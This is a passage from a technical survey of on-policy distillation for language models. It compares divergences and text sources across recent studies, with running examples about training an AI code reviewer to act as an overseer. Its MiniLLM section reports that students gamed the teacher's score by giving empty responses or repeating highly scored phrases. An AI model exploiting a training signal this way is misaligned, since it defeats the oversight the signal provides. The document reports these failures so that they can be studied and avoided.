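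Scoring a text is much faster than writing it, because a model writes tokens one after another but can score a finished text in a single pass. *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, adds that training can use partial rollouts, because a token's score doesn't depend on how the text ends. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the teacher as a separate service that scored finished rollouts while the student was still writing others, so the teacher added almost nothing to the elapsed time, though it still used hardware. They also capped the advantage in both directions. Without a cap, a token with a student probability of 0.6 and a teacher probability of one in a million would have an advantage of −13.3 and could dominate the update.

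### Choices within the algorithm

The basic version compares the two models only on the token the student wrote, so a token the student gives a probability of 0.01 goes unscored in about 99 rollouts out of 100. Developers can instead compare the models over the whole vocabulary. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on a 4-billion-parameter model in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. With the whole-vocabulary version, the model solved 84.1% of one set of competition problems and 60.0% of another at least once in eight attempts, compared with 82.1% and 57.3% with the basic version. The whole-vocabulary version also needed more memory.

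A compromise is to compare only the teacher's k most likely tokens, but summing the reverse KL over just those tokens gives the wrong target. Each term Q · ln(Q/P), where Q is the student's probability for a token and P is the teacher's, is lowest at Q = P/e. The student would therefore minimize the loss by giving each of those tokens about 37% of the teacher's probability and putting the rest of its probability on tokens that the loss ignores. Ma and colleagues add P − Q to each term, which moves the minimum to Q = P.

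The exact size of the advantage may not matter much. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaces it with a binary reward that only ensures updates move toward the teacher, and reports comparable or better results.

Reverse KL can reduce the variety of a student's outputs because it tends to fit only one peak of the teacher's probabilities. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied the divergence and the source of the text separately, and found that reverse KL was the main reason students trained with on-policy distillation produced outputs with little variety. Training on student-written text increased variety, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of the divergence. A developer whose reviewer produces too little variety should therefore probably change the divergence before changing the source of the text.

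### From DAgger to industrial use

Agarwal and colleagues treated distillation as imitation learning with an expert the student can query, as in DAgger. Their method lets the user choose what fraction of the training text the student writes, from none to all, and whether to use forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture. The best divergence depended on the task. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had 77 to 800 million. Training on student-written text improved the students' starting scores by 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. All the students had already trained on reference answers, because the teacher's feedback is useful only if the student can write passable text.

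In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) derived the log-ratio score from the reverse KL between whole texts. An early token affects everything after it, so their derivation credits each token with its own log ratio plus those of all the later tokens. This is more complete mathematically, but the totals were noisy and favoured short texts so strongly that students learned to give empty responses. Some students, especially small ones, also produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly.

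Gu and colleagues therefore computed each token's immediate score over the whole vocabulary and averaged the later scores over the remaining length. They also sampled training text from a mixture of 80% student and 20% teacher probabilities, so the text was no longer strictly on-policy. Thinking Machines Lab ignores the later scores and found no improvement from including them.

In 2025 and 2026, large developers were using the method on their main models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its use for six smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Each model trained first on teacher text and then on its own text, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. This order makes sense because teacher text can introduce skills the student would almost never show by itself, and the second stage can then correct how the student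 uses them.

Other developers use on-policy distillation to combine specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merging them into a single student with reverse KL. Ma and colleagues did the same for Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash. They trained every specialist from the student's own starting model, so that teacher and student would begin with similar behavior, and had the specialist in each subject score the student's rollouts in that subject. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the student's score rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, just below its teacher's 74.2%. A developer could try this with reviewers, for example by training one on security flaws and another on performance problems, then merging them.

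### The Qwen3 and Thinking Machines results

Yang and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on text from the teacher. Both runs used only mathematics and coding questions. The scores on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, are averages over 64 attempts at each problem.

| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
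|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not given |
| Teacher text, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Teacher text, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on all three tests and used about a tenth of the GPU hours, though that figure appears to exclude the hours spent training the teacher. The student wrote its own text in both runs, so this is not evidence that student-written text is better to train on than teacher-written text. The runs differed in their feedback. In reinforcement learning, the student had to discover good solutions from rewards for complete answers, whereas in distillation, a model that already solved such problems well scored every token.

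Yang and colleagues also suggest that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning changed neither share. Each set has 30 problems, though, so each increase amounts to one extra problem.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with a basic version of the algorithm. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on QwQ-32B's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought the AIME'24 score to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The lab used Qwen3-8B, a fully trained model of the same size as the student, as the teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model. It still based its compute estimates on the larger teacher.

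The estimated savings depend on what one counts. They are relative to reaching 70% by training on more teacher text, which Thinking Machines Lab estimates would take about 2 million prompts.

| Situation | Cost counted for more teacher text | Cost counted for on-policy distillation | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher text already exists | Training the student | Training the student and scoring by the teacher | 9 times |
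| The same, in GPU hours | Training the student | As above, but scoring runs efficiently in parallel | About 18 times |
| The teacher still has to write the text | Writing by the teacher and training the student | Training the student and scoring by the teacher | About 30 times |

Nobody ran the 2-million-prompt training. Its score is extrapolated from the trend up to 400,000 prompts, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that the trend might stall. The compute figures also seem to start at the 60% checkpoint, since the longer run is listed at four times the compute of the first 400,000 prompts rather than five. Adding the compute needed to reach the checkpoint to both sides reduces the savings from 9 to about 3.4 times and from 30 to about 4.4 times. On-policy distillation still uses less compute, but a developer starting from a base model should expect the smaller savings.

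In a second experiment, which compared the feedback more directly, Thinking Machines Lab trained a copy of the base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for the original base model. The student matched its teacher in under 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The lab's explanation is that a reward for a whole rollout carries a fixed amount of information, while scores for every token carry more as the rollout gets longer. Producing the teacher still required reinforcement learning, so the method saves computation only in copying a good strategy that a model has already found.

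### Likely text and true text

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student with 4 billion parameters answered a trick question from SimpleBench. The question seems to require arithmetic about ice cubes in a frying pan, but the correct answer is 0 because the cubes melt. The student treated it as a pure mathematics problem and gave a wrong number. The teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, could solve the problem itself. It gave low scores to tokens that began the phrases leading the student astray, but it did not penalize the wrong final answer.

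This is how the formula should behave. Once the text has left out the melting and worked through the arithmetic, the resulting number is the obvious next thing to write. If the student gives that number a probability of 0.98 and the teacher gives it 0.97, the advantage is −0.01. The teacher's probability measures how likely the number is to come next in this text, and a false statement can be very likely when it follows from an earlier mistake.

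This can help training, because the student learns to avoid the wrong turn and so should reach the wrong answer less often. But the score at the end of a review is a poor guide to whether the verdict is correct. Suppose a review calls the /safedir check safe, gives three reasons and approves the code. Even a teacher that would have found the flaw by itself may give "approve" a high probability at that point. Training can correct the review only if the teacher gives a higher probability to something else earlier, such as the word "unsafe" or a test with the path /safedir_old/notes.txt. If the teacher also gives "safe" a fairly high probability there, the whole review may avoid a large penalty.

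Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. But the teacher can be wrong, so a low value doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The teacher can also give worthless text a high score, as with the repeated phrases in *MiniLLM*. After a phrase has appeared several times, another repetition is likely. This problem may be smaller when each token receives only its own score, because training then doesn't reward the student for steering toward text that is easy to predict.

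### One model as student and teacher

A teacher with different training or information from the student can also help, even if it isn't a stronger model overall. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the company knowledge score rose to 41%. Developers who retrain a reviewer on a new codebase could likewise use its earlier version as the teacher.

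Zhao and colleagues use the same model as student and teacher but give the teacher more information. The student's prompt contains only a problem, such as finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt adds a reference solution, whose answer is 14, and an instruction to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. The student writes a rollout, and both student and teacher compute next-token probabilities along it. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher keeps the model's original parameters throughout, which made training more stable.

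For a reviewer, the extra information could be a description of a known bug. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2 after "This path check is", but 0.9 when its prompt also says that paths into /safedir_old pass the check. "Unsafe" then has an advantage of ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ +1.50. Ideally, the reviewer learns to look for this kind of flaw. But it may also learn to write "unsafe" more often without recognizing the flaw, since it won't have the description when it is deployed.

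Zhao and colleagues tested the method on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model size | Before training | Trained on the reference solutions | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 28.8 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| 4 billion | 48.3 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| 8 billion | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.2 |

The improvements are modest, about two points over the starting model, but self-distillation was 4 to 8 times as efficient as GRPO in tokens generated. It used one rollout of up to 2,048 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,384 tokens. Self-distillation had no advantage over GRPO in the smallest model, which fits the explanation that a model has to understand a solution before it can learn from it. The advantage also disappears in models of any size when the problems are too hard for them.

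The term "self-distillation" is slightly misleading because a stronger model had written the reference solutions. Showing these solutions to the teacher copy worked better at all three sizes than training the student on them directly, perhaps because the student practised on its own rollouts or because it learned from full probabilities.

Even with the reference solution, the teacher copy can reinforce tokens that plausibly continue a wrong answer, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*. They therefore check the final answers and combine the resulting rewards with distillation. They apply the distillation loss only to rollouts that score above the average for their problem, and reduce the loss's weight toward the end of training.

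### What each variant needs

| Variant | Information it needs | Main practical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring only the tokens written | The teacher's probability for each of the student's tokens | A shared vocabulary |
| Comparing the whole vocabulary or the top k tokens | The teacher's probabilities for those tokens at every position | A shared vocabulary, and more memory or data transfer |
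| Merging several specialists | Probabilities from every specialist, and a label showing which one should score each input | A shared vocabulary, and preferably a shared starting model |
| Self-distillation with extra information | A reference solution or other gold label for each input | A model that can understand the solution |

A shared vocabulary means both models divide text into the same tokens. If the student writes "unsafe" as one token and the teacher's vocabulary splits it into "un" and "safe", there is no single teacher probability to subtract for that token. Models from the same family usually share a vocabulary, and in self-distillation the teacher and student always do.

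Access to probabilities is often a bigger obstacle. Gu and colleagues distinguish white-box distillation, in which developers can read the teacher's probabilities, from black-box distillation, in which they receive only its text. White-box distillation is possible with any model whose weights can be downloaded, but many of the strongest models are available only through services that may not return probabilities for text the student wrote. Song and Zheng describe methods that still let the student learn from its own rollouts by having such a teacher score complete rollouts or choose between them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the critiques in *Steer, Don't Solve*. The student then gets feedback on which critique the teacher preferred, but not on which words made the difference.

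## When do the student's own outputs beat the teacher's?

The results from Qwen3 and Thinking Machines Lab don't show whether having the student write new text throughout training is worth the extra resources. Several studies from 2026 test this more directly. They trained models to solve problems, mostly in mathematics, science and coding. None of them trained a critic or a judge, so applying their results to overseers is an inference. The inference is most reasonable for overseers that write long reasoning, because they face the same prefix shift. The studies provide little evidence about input shift.

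### Fresh rollouts against a fixed set

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, compared ordinary on-policy distillation with a variant that takes less compute. In the variant, the initial student answers every training question once, the teacher scores those answers once, and training uses this fixed set throughout. The loss is the usual log ratio, and the software recomputes the student's term as the student changes, but the text becomes off-policy after the first update. One pass through the questions takes about 110 steps, so for most of the comparison the student sees each stored answer only once. The methods differ in whether the current student or the initial student wrote the text.

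The comparison covered 17 teacher–student pairs, with students of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and teachers of up to 235 billion. Both methods used the same mathematics questions in the same order. On four sets of competition problems, training on the fixed set scored higher for 14 of the 17 pairs, by as much as 13.1 points at the last step.

The size of its lead depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the overlap ratio, as Li, Zuo and colleagues had done in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). At each position t of a rollout, let S_K(t) be the K tokens that the student considers most likely to come next, and T_K(t) the K tokens that the teacher considers most likely after the same text. Then

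Overlap(t) = |S_K(t) ∩ T_K(t)| / K

and the ratio for a pair is the average over all positions in the initial student's rollouts. Zhao and colleagues used K = 64. For a small example with K = 4, suppose a review reads "This path check is". The student's top four tokens are "safe", "correct", "fine" and "unsafe", and the teacher's are "unsafe", "vulnerable", "safe" and "incomplete". They share two of the four, so the overlap is 0.5. The ratio ignores how likely each token is, so two models can overlap completely and still disagree about which word should come next.

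The table groups the 17 pairs by overlap. The lead is the average gap between the two accuracy curves over the whole of training.

| Overlap at the start | Number of pairs | Lead of the fixed set, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 56.9% to 63.8% | 9 | +1.5 to +7.6 |
| 69.4% to 73.9% | 5 | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| 79.7% to 89.3% | 3 | −1.4 to +0.1 |

Across all pairs, the fixed set's lead and the overlap have a correlation of −0.73, but most of that comes from differences between the groups. Among the nine pairs with the lowest overlap, the correlation is only about −0.06, so the overlap can be used to identify a mismatched pair but not to predict how badly fresh rollouts will do. The students in those nine pairs are also all Qwen3 models, and something else about that family could matter. However, the choice of teacher mattered even for a single student. With Qwen3-1.7B, the fixed set led by 3.3 to 7.1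 points under three teachers from the later Instruct-2507 series, and by 0.5 to 1.4 points under the original Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which overlap more with the student.

Two pairs from opposite ends of the range look like this:

| | Qwen3-1.7B, taught by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Nemotron-Cascade-2, taught by its mathematics expert |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap at the start | 62.5% | 89.3% |
| Student before training | 9.0 | 67.1 |
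| Teacher | 47.5 | 74.4 |
| Fresh rollouts | 26.2 | 74.1 |
| Fixed set | 39.8 | 74.1 |
| GPU hours, fresh rollouts | 56.8 | 301.4 |
| GPU hours, fixed set | 5.0 | 66.4 |

The first column exaggerates the difference. Zhao and colleagues took the 26.2 from another paper, whose run allowed training rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens, against 4,000 for the fixed set. When both methods had the 4,000-token limit, the gap at the last step was 9.5 points. With the shorter limit, fresh rollouts also take only 11.7 GPU hours, which is about 2.3 times as many as the fixed set needs, instead of 11.4 times. The Nemotron pair had equal limits, and the fixed set gave the same accuracy for less than a quarter of the computation.

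### Why fresh rollouts can get worse

Fresh rollouts can deteriorate during training. Zhao and colleagues tracked rollout length for 16 pairs, and in 15 of them the fresh rollouts ended up 7% to 113% longer than the initial student's. On a question about the hundreds digit of a sum, the initial student of one low-overlap pair correctly answered 2 in 5,688 tokens. After 201 steps of on-policy distillation, the student got the right total for the hundreds column but kept switching between 2 and 3 for the digit, and it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens without an answer.

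The teacher would not write such a long, wavering text, so its probabilities along it may be a poor training signal. The evidence fits this explanation. In 15 of the 16 pairs, fresh rollouts contained a smaller share of tokens that the teacher rated more probable than the student did. Raising the length limit hurt a low-overlap pair and helped a high-overlap one. On low-overlap pairs, students that switched from the fixed set to fresh rollouts moved toward the accuracy reached with fresh rollouts alone, whatever their accuracy before the switch. On a pair with 86.8% overlap, the same switch improved the student.

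Cutting the rollouts short does not fully solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained students on only the first quarter of each stored answer, using more answers per question to keep the number of tokens equal. The students learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than those trained on complete answers. A reviewer's training text should therefore probably include the verdict, even if the teacher's scores are more reliable near the beginning.

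Zhao and colleagues also replaced the stored student answers with teacher-written ones and changed nothing else. The teacher-written set did worse on both pairs they tried, so a fixed set isn't enough by itself, and it helps if the student wrote the answers. The student also has to write reasonably well. When the student was a base model, which has had no instruction training, its stored answers were too poor and fresh rollouts worked better.

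Fresh rollouts may also compare better with a fixed set in coding than in mathematics. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes both methods as baselines for distilling Qwen3-8B into two smaller students. The fixed set did better in all six mathematics comparisons, but fresh rollouts did better in three of the four coding comparisons. This is weak evidence because many of the gaps are under two points, but it suggests that the mathematics results may not carry over to code reviewers.

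### The source of the text and the direction of KL

Piskorz and colleagues separately varied the source of the text, the direction of KL and the learning rate (the size of each training step). Their main experiments used teachers with 8 billion parameters and students with 1 billion, on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers are combined to reach a target. They first trained a teacher for each task so that it had something to teach.

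Averaged over the tasks, the best setting with student-written text reached 72% and the best with teacher-written text reached 73%. Forward KL scored between 71% and 73% with either source and either learning rate, whereas reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. The medical task shows how much reverse KL can depend on the source:

| Loss and learning rate | Student-written text | Teacher-written text |
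|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, lower rate | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Forward KL, higher rate | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| Reverse KL, lower rate | 69.3% | 5.7% |
| Reverse KL, higher rate | 59.3% | 46.0% |

The 5.7% varied a lot between runs, and it rose to 27.0% when the teacher wrote its text with more randomness. Even so, a developer who compared the two sources only under reverse KL would conclude that student-written text is essential, while one who compared them only under forward KL would conclude that it makes little difference or does slightly worse.

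The reason lies in the gradients. A language model gives every token a raw score, the logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. As before, Q(v) is the student's probability of token v and P(v) is the teacher's. D is the reverse KL at that position. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's logit for v is

- forward KL: Q(v) − P(v)
- reverse KL: Q(v) · [ ln( Q(v) / P(v) ) − D ]

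Suppose the next word can only be "safe" or "unsafe", and the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.001. The slope for "unsafe" is −0.899 under forward KL and about −0.009 under reverse KL, so reverse KL pushes the student toward the teacher's word about a hundredth as hard. Reverse KL can also push too hard, when the teacher gives almost no probability to a word that the student gives a high one. If the student gives "safe" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the slope is 0.5 under forward KL and about 3.5 under reverse KL, and the reverse KL slope keeps growing as the teacher's probability shrinks.

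Forward KL's slope always stays between −1 and 1, so every position where the models differ adds a moderate correction, and replacing a few prefixes changes the total only a little. Under reverse KL, the total depends heavily on which prefixes come up. Teacher-written text leads to positions where the student gives the right next word very little probability, and reverse KL barely corrects the student there. At other positions, a single word can dominate the update. Reverse KL works well when the student gives substantial probability to a word that the teacher considers unlikely, and the student's own text contains more of these positions.

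Piskorz and colleagues tested this explanation by sampling text from blends of the two models, ranging from more teacher-like than the teacher to more student-like than the student. With forward KL, accuracy on Countdown stayed above 80% across the blends and varied by only 5.2 points at the lower learning rate. With reverse KL at the same learning rate, accuracy was much higher at the student's end of the range.

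Zhao and colleagues tested teacher-written answers using the log ratio for reverse KL as the loss. Piskorz and colleagues found that this kind of loss does badly on teacher-written text. Teacher-written answers might have done better with forward KL, so the test gives a reason to avoid using them with reverse KL, but not to avoid teacher-written text in general.

### Where student-written text still helped

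The clearest benefit appeared on problems harder than the training problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained students on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. At the lower learning rate, students trained on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher than students trained on the teacher's, under both directions of KL. This could matter for a reviewer that must check harder code than it trained on.

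But the advantage did not reliably last through further training. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, students that had first trained on teacher-written text scored highest, although they scored near 0% when reinforcement learning began. A developer who plans to use an overseer straight after distillation has more reason to train it on student-written text than one who plans to continue with reinforcement learning.

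Training on the student's own text may also work better when answers are longer, as the theory of compounding errors would suggest. Teacher answers average only 94 to 135 tokens in the three main tasks, but they averaged 622 in an additional mathematics experiment, where student-written text with reverse KL did best. Scores in that experiment rose from 53.1% before training to between 53.3% and 59.0%, depending on the setting. However, each setting had only one run, and its score came from the checkpoint that did best on the test itself.

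The source of the training text made little difference to forgetting. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one, whichever model wrote the text. Developers who want to preserve a reviewer's other skills should probably lower the learning rate before changing the source.

The source of the training text did affect whether the student picked up the teacher's style. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to answer science questions only in Spanish and trained a student that normally answered in English. The student switched to Spanish almost completely when trained on teacher-written text, or with forward KL on either source. When trained on its own text with reverse KL, it mostly kept to English. They explain that a teacher given a half-finished English answer still predicts that English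 will follow, despite its instruction. Reverse KL lets the student match this English continuation without having to cover the Spanish one.

A teacher could pass on habits to a student reviewer, such as praising the code before criticising it. Training on student-written text and using reverse KL might keep out some of these habits, but might also keep out useful ones, such as always running a test before giving a verdict, if the student never does this on its own.

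### What the teacher has to offer

Li and colleagues give two conditions for on-policy distillation to work. The student and teacher must have compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must have learned something that the student has not already learned from similar training.

They tested the first condition by teaching Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had roughly similar scores. One was the standard Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode. The other was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 4B base model. This second teacher had a higher overlap with the student at the start and produced the better student. The two overlap ratios converged later in training, but the gap in accuracy remained.

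The test of the second condition compared larger models from the student's own training pipeline with versions of the same models given more reinforcement learning. The original models helped only a little, while the versions with extra training closed much more of the gap between student and teacher.

Li and colleagues found stronger evidence in a reverse experiment with JustRL-1.5B, which was made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B. When they used R1-Distill-1.5B as its teacher, JustRL-1.5B lost practically everything it had gained. They then tried R1-Distill-7B, which scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, and the student fell to about the same level. On the student's text, the larger model's probabilities were apparently almost the same as the smaller one's. Thinking Machines Lab had restored a model's lost skills by using its earlier version as the teacher, but the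 same procedure can erase a real improvement. A team that has improved a reviewer with reinforcement learning should therefore check that a larger model from the same family helps as a teacher before relying on it.

The evidence conflicts on whether training the student on teacher-written text first can repair a mismatched student-teacher pair. Li and colleagues rescued failing runs with this warm-up, which raised the overlap. Zhao and colleagues tried a similar warm-up on two pairs, but it raised the overlap by less than one percentage point, and students then trained on the fixed set were less accurate than those trained on it without the warm-up. Their students had already been through instruction training, so they may have had less to gain.

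### How reliable the teacher is on text it didn't write

A language model may not be the reliable expert that DAgger assumes. Piskorz and colleagues found that, at the start of training, teachers gave the tokens in student-written text an average probability of about 20%, compared with about 90% for tokens in their own text. Li and colleagues found that the quality of the teacher's scores fell as a rollout went on, and that instability began at the later tokens.

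In the worst case, neither model can predict how the text should continue. When Piskorz and colleagues used forward KL on student-written text, there was a phase of training when the teacher was as uncertain in the later parts of some rollouts as if it were choosing at random among about 163,000 tokens. The student was just as uncertain, so the KL divergence was close to zero, and a developer watching only that number would have thought the training was going well. The students recovered because the teacher could still correct the beginning of each answer, which made the next part clearer, and so on through the rest of the text.

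In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a teacher's advice matches what would help the student succeed. At points where the student might write different tokens, they had it finish the answer many times from each token and counted how often it was right. This took roughly 45,000 to 200,000 extra rollouts per question. They used the counts to calculate the change in the student's probabilities that would most improve its success, then compared the direction of that change with the direction of the change distillation would make. They report the comparison as a cosine, which is 1 if the directions agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

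For two small students on two question sets, the average cosine was between 0.028 and 0.058 on rollouts that ended in a wrong answer and between 0.001 and 0.012 on those that ended in a right answer. The teacher's advice therefore helps more when the student is failing, which supports DAgger's idea of collecting the teacher's advice in the bad situations the student itself reaches. But all these averages are close to zero. Many disagreements between teacher and student are about wording, such as "four" or "4", and the size of a disagreement hardly predicts whether the advice is useful.

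A simpler experiment gives a similar result. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) took 512 answers by the student, Qwen3-1.7B, and found the point in each where the predictions of the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, differed most from the student's. They put in the teacher's preferred token and let the student finish. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Zhao and colleagues used the same low-overlap pair when they found fresh rollouts much worse than the fixed set. On-policy distillation still improved this student in both studies, so corrections that are useless on average when made singly can help when training combines many of them.

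A teacher's ability to solve a problem only roughly predicts how useful its advice on that problem will be. Ai and colleagues varied how much weight training gave to questions that the teacher had answered wrongly. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 55.0% when these questions had full weight, 55.5% when they were left out and 56.4% when they had reduced weight. It was 57.1% when the weight also depended on the individual rollout. To set the weight for each rollout, they first trained a copy of the student only on questions that the teacher had solved, then gave more weight to rollouts that this training had made consistently more likely. The differences are small, but they suggest that a teacher that misses a bug can still give some useful advice on a review of the same code.

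Di, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* that when a student learns from several equally weighted teachers, minimising forward KL leads it to the ordinary average of their probabilities, while minimising reverse KL leads it to their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose one security expert gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.99 and two other teachers can't tell and give it 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.66 and the geometric mean is 0.82, so reverse KL stays closer to the expert's judgement. If one of the other two is confidently wrong and gives "unsafe" 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.50 and the geometric mean is only 0.18. Developers who merge specialist reviewers with reverse KL should therefore use each specialist only on inputs within its specialty.

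### Following the teacher only when it helps

A stronger teacher can also recommend a method that the student can't carry out. Suppose a reviewer can look for the /safedir flaw in two ways. Running a test gives both models the right verdict 50% of the time. A formal argument about path names works 95% of the time for the teacher and 10% for the student. The teacher chooses the argument in 90% of reviews and is right in 90.5% overall. The student chooses it in 10% of reviews and is right in 46% overall.

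An update now moves the student 5% of the way toward the teacher, both in how often it chooses the argument and in how well it handles it. The student is then right in only 45% of reviews. It must move about 35% of the way to get back to 46%, and a small student may never get that far. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that such cases exist even if the loss also includes a reward for correct answers.

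Their method weights each of the teacher's suggestions by its benefit to the student. For a token a after the text h, this benefit is

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Here Q(h, a) is the student's chance of success if it writes a and then finishes by itself, and V(h) is its chance if it also chooses the next token itself. This A compares chances of success, unlike the log-ratio advantage in on-policy distillation. Training encourages the teacher's suggestions when A is positive and discourages them when it is negative.

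Measuring A directly would take many extra rollouts, so Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate its effect from the ones they already have. If a rollout does better than the others for the same question, training makes its tokens more likely, especially those the teacher also favours, and makes the teacher's alternatives less likely. If it does worse, training does the reverse. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B, trained separately on mathematics and coding.

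| Training | AIME'24 | AMC (mathematics) | HumanEval (coding) | MultiPL-E (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 40.1 | 68.3 | 31.4 |
| Fixed example solutions | 23.3 | 53.5 | 69.5 | 31.0 |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 32.1 | 61.8 | 71.3 | 33.3 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 32.6 | 61.0 | 68.3 | 33.2 |
| Weighted by benefit to the student | 35.0 | 65.1 | 74.4 | 32.5 |

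In mathematics, training on student-written text worked much better than training on fixed solutions, though the comparison also changes the feedback from finished text to the teacher's probabilities. Weighting by benefit further improved three of the four scores. Using the method to train a reviewer would require gold labels to decide which rollouts succeeded, which is feasible for bugs that a test can confirm but harder for comments about design.

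### When better text from another model wins

In preference training, the student learns from pairs of complete answers, one better than the other, and doesn't need a teacher's probabilities. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs written by the student with pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model. In both cases, a reward model chose the best and worst of five answers.

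Training on the larger model's answers worked clearly better than training on the student's own when the student was a version of Mistral-7B with little training beyond the basics. It also worked better for Gemma-2-2B, but only by 50.7% to 50.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a judge model compares answers. The student's own answers worked better for Llama-3-8B (48.1% to 46.9%) and Gemma-2-9B (68.4% to 65.8%). The choice of the other model also mattered, since Gemma-2-9B reached only 57.2% with answers from Athene-70B.

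Wang and colleagues got better results than with either source alone by having the larger model write the first 2 to 8 tokens of an answer and the student write the rest. Llama-3-8B reached 50.6% and Gemma-2-9B reached 71.9%. For Gemma-2-9B, the mixed answers had an average reward of 0.150, compared with 0.147 for its own answers and 0.151 for complete answers by the larger model. They also scored 0.90 on a measure of how natural the text was for the student, which is near 1 for text it would readily write. Its own answers scored 0.91 and the larger model's scored 0.54. A few words can change the aim of an answer, so if a teacher opens a review with "Test a path", the student may know how to continue.

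### Closeness to both models

Most of these results could be explained if training text has to be close to what both models would write. A student trained on text it would never write learns to handle situations it won't reach, and the scores are unreliable on text the teacher would never write. Teacher-written text has the first problem, and fresh student text has the second once the student begins to ramble. When the models already resemble each other, fresh student text is close to both, which would explain why it catches up at high overlap. Using a fixed set of text from a competent student, or having the teacher write a short opening, is a compromise between staying close to the student and staying close to the teacher.

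The loss changes how much each requirement matters. Forward KL still corrects the student on text it would not write, so training on teacher-written text does less harm with this loss. Reverse KL works better when the text comes from the student.

Before training an overseer, a developer can check most of these conditions by having the initial student review a few hundred held-out programs and the teacher score those reviews.

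| Measurement | Result | Choice it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Top-64 overlap on the student's own reviews | Above about 80% | Fresh student text, or a fixed set if cost matters more |
| The same | Below about 64% | A fixed set from the initial student |
| Accuracy of the initial student's reviews against gold labels | Very low | Teacher-written text first, then fresh student text |
| Feedback available from the teacher | Finished text only | Teacher-written text, or student reviews that the teacher ranks |
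| Accuracy of each source under the chosen loss, in a short trial | Nearly equal, as is likely with forward KL | Teacher-written text, because it is cheaper |
| Length of fresh reviews during training | Rising without better verdicts | A fixed set |
| Difficulty of the code in use | Clearly harder than in training | Fresh student text |
| How often the student reaches the right verdict after taking the teacher's suggested step | No more often than without it | Teacher suggestions weighted by their benefit to the student |

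The overlap thresholds come from 17 pairs of models that solved mathematics problems. Reviews contain more quoted code and fixed phrases, where any two models are likely to overlap, so the thresholds for reviews may well be higher.

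## Should a critic learn from its own critiques or a stronger model's?

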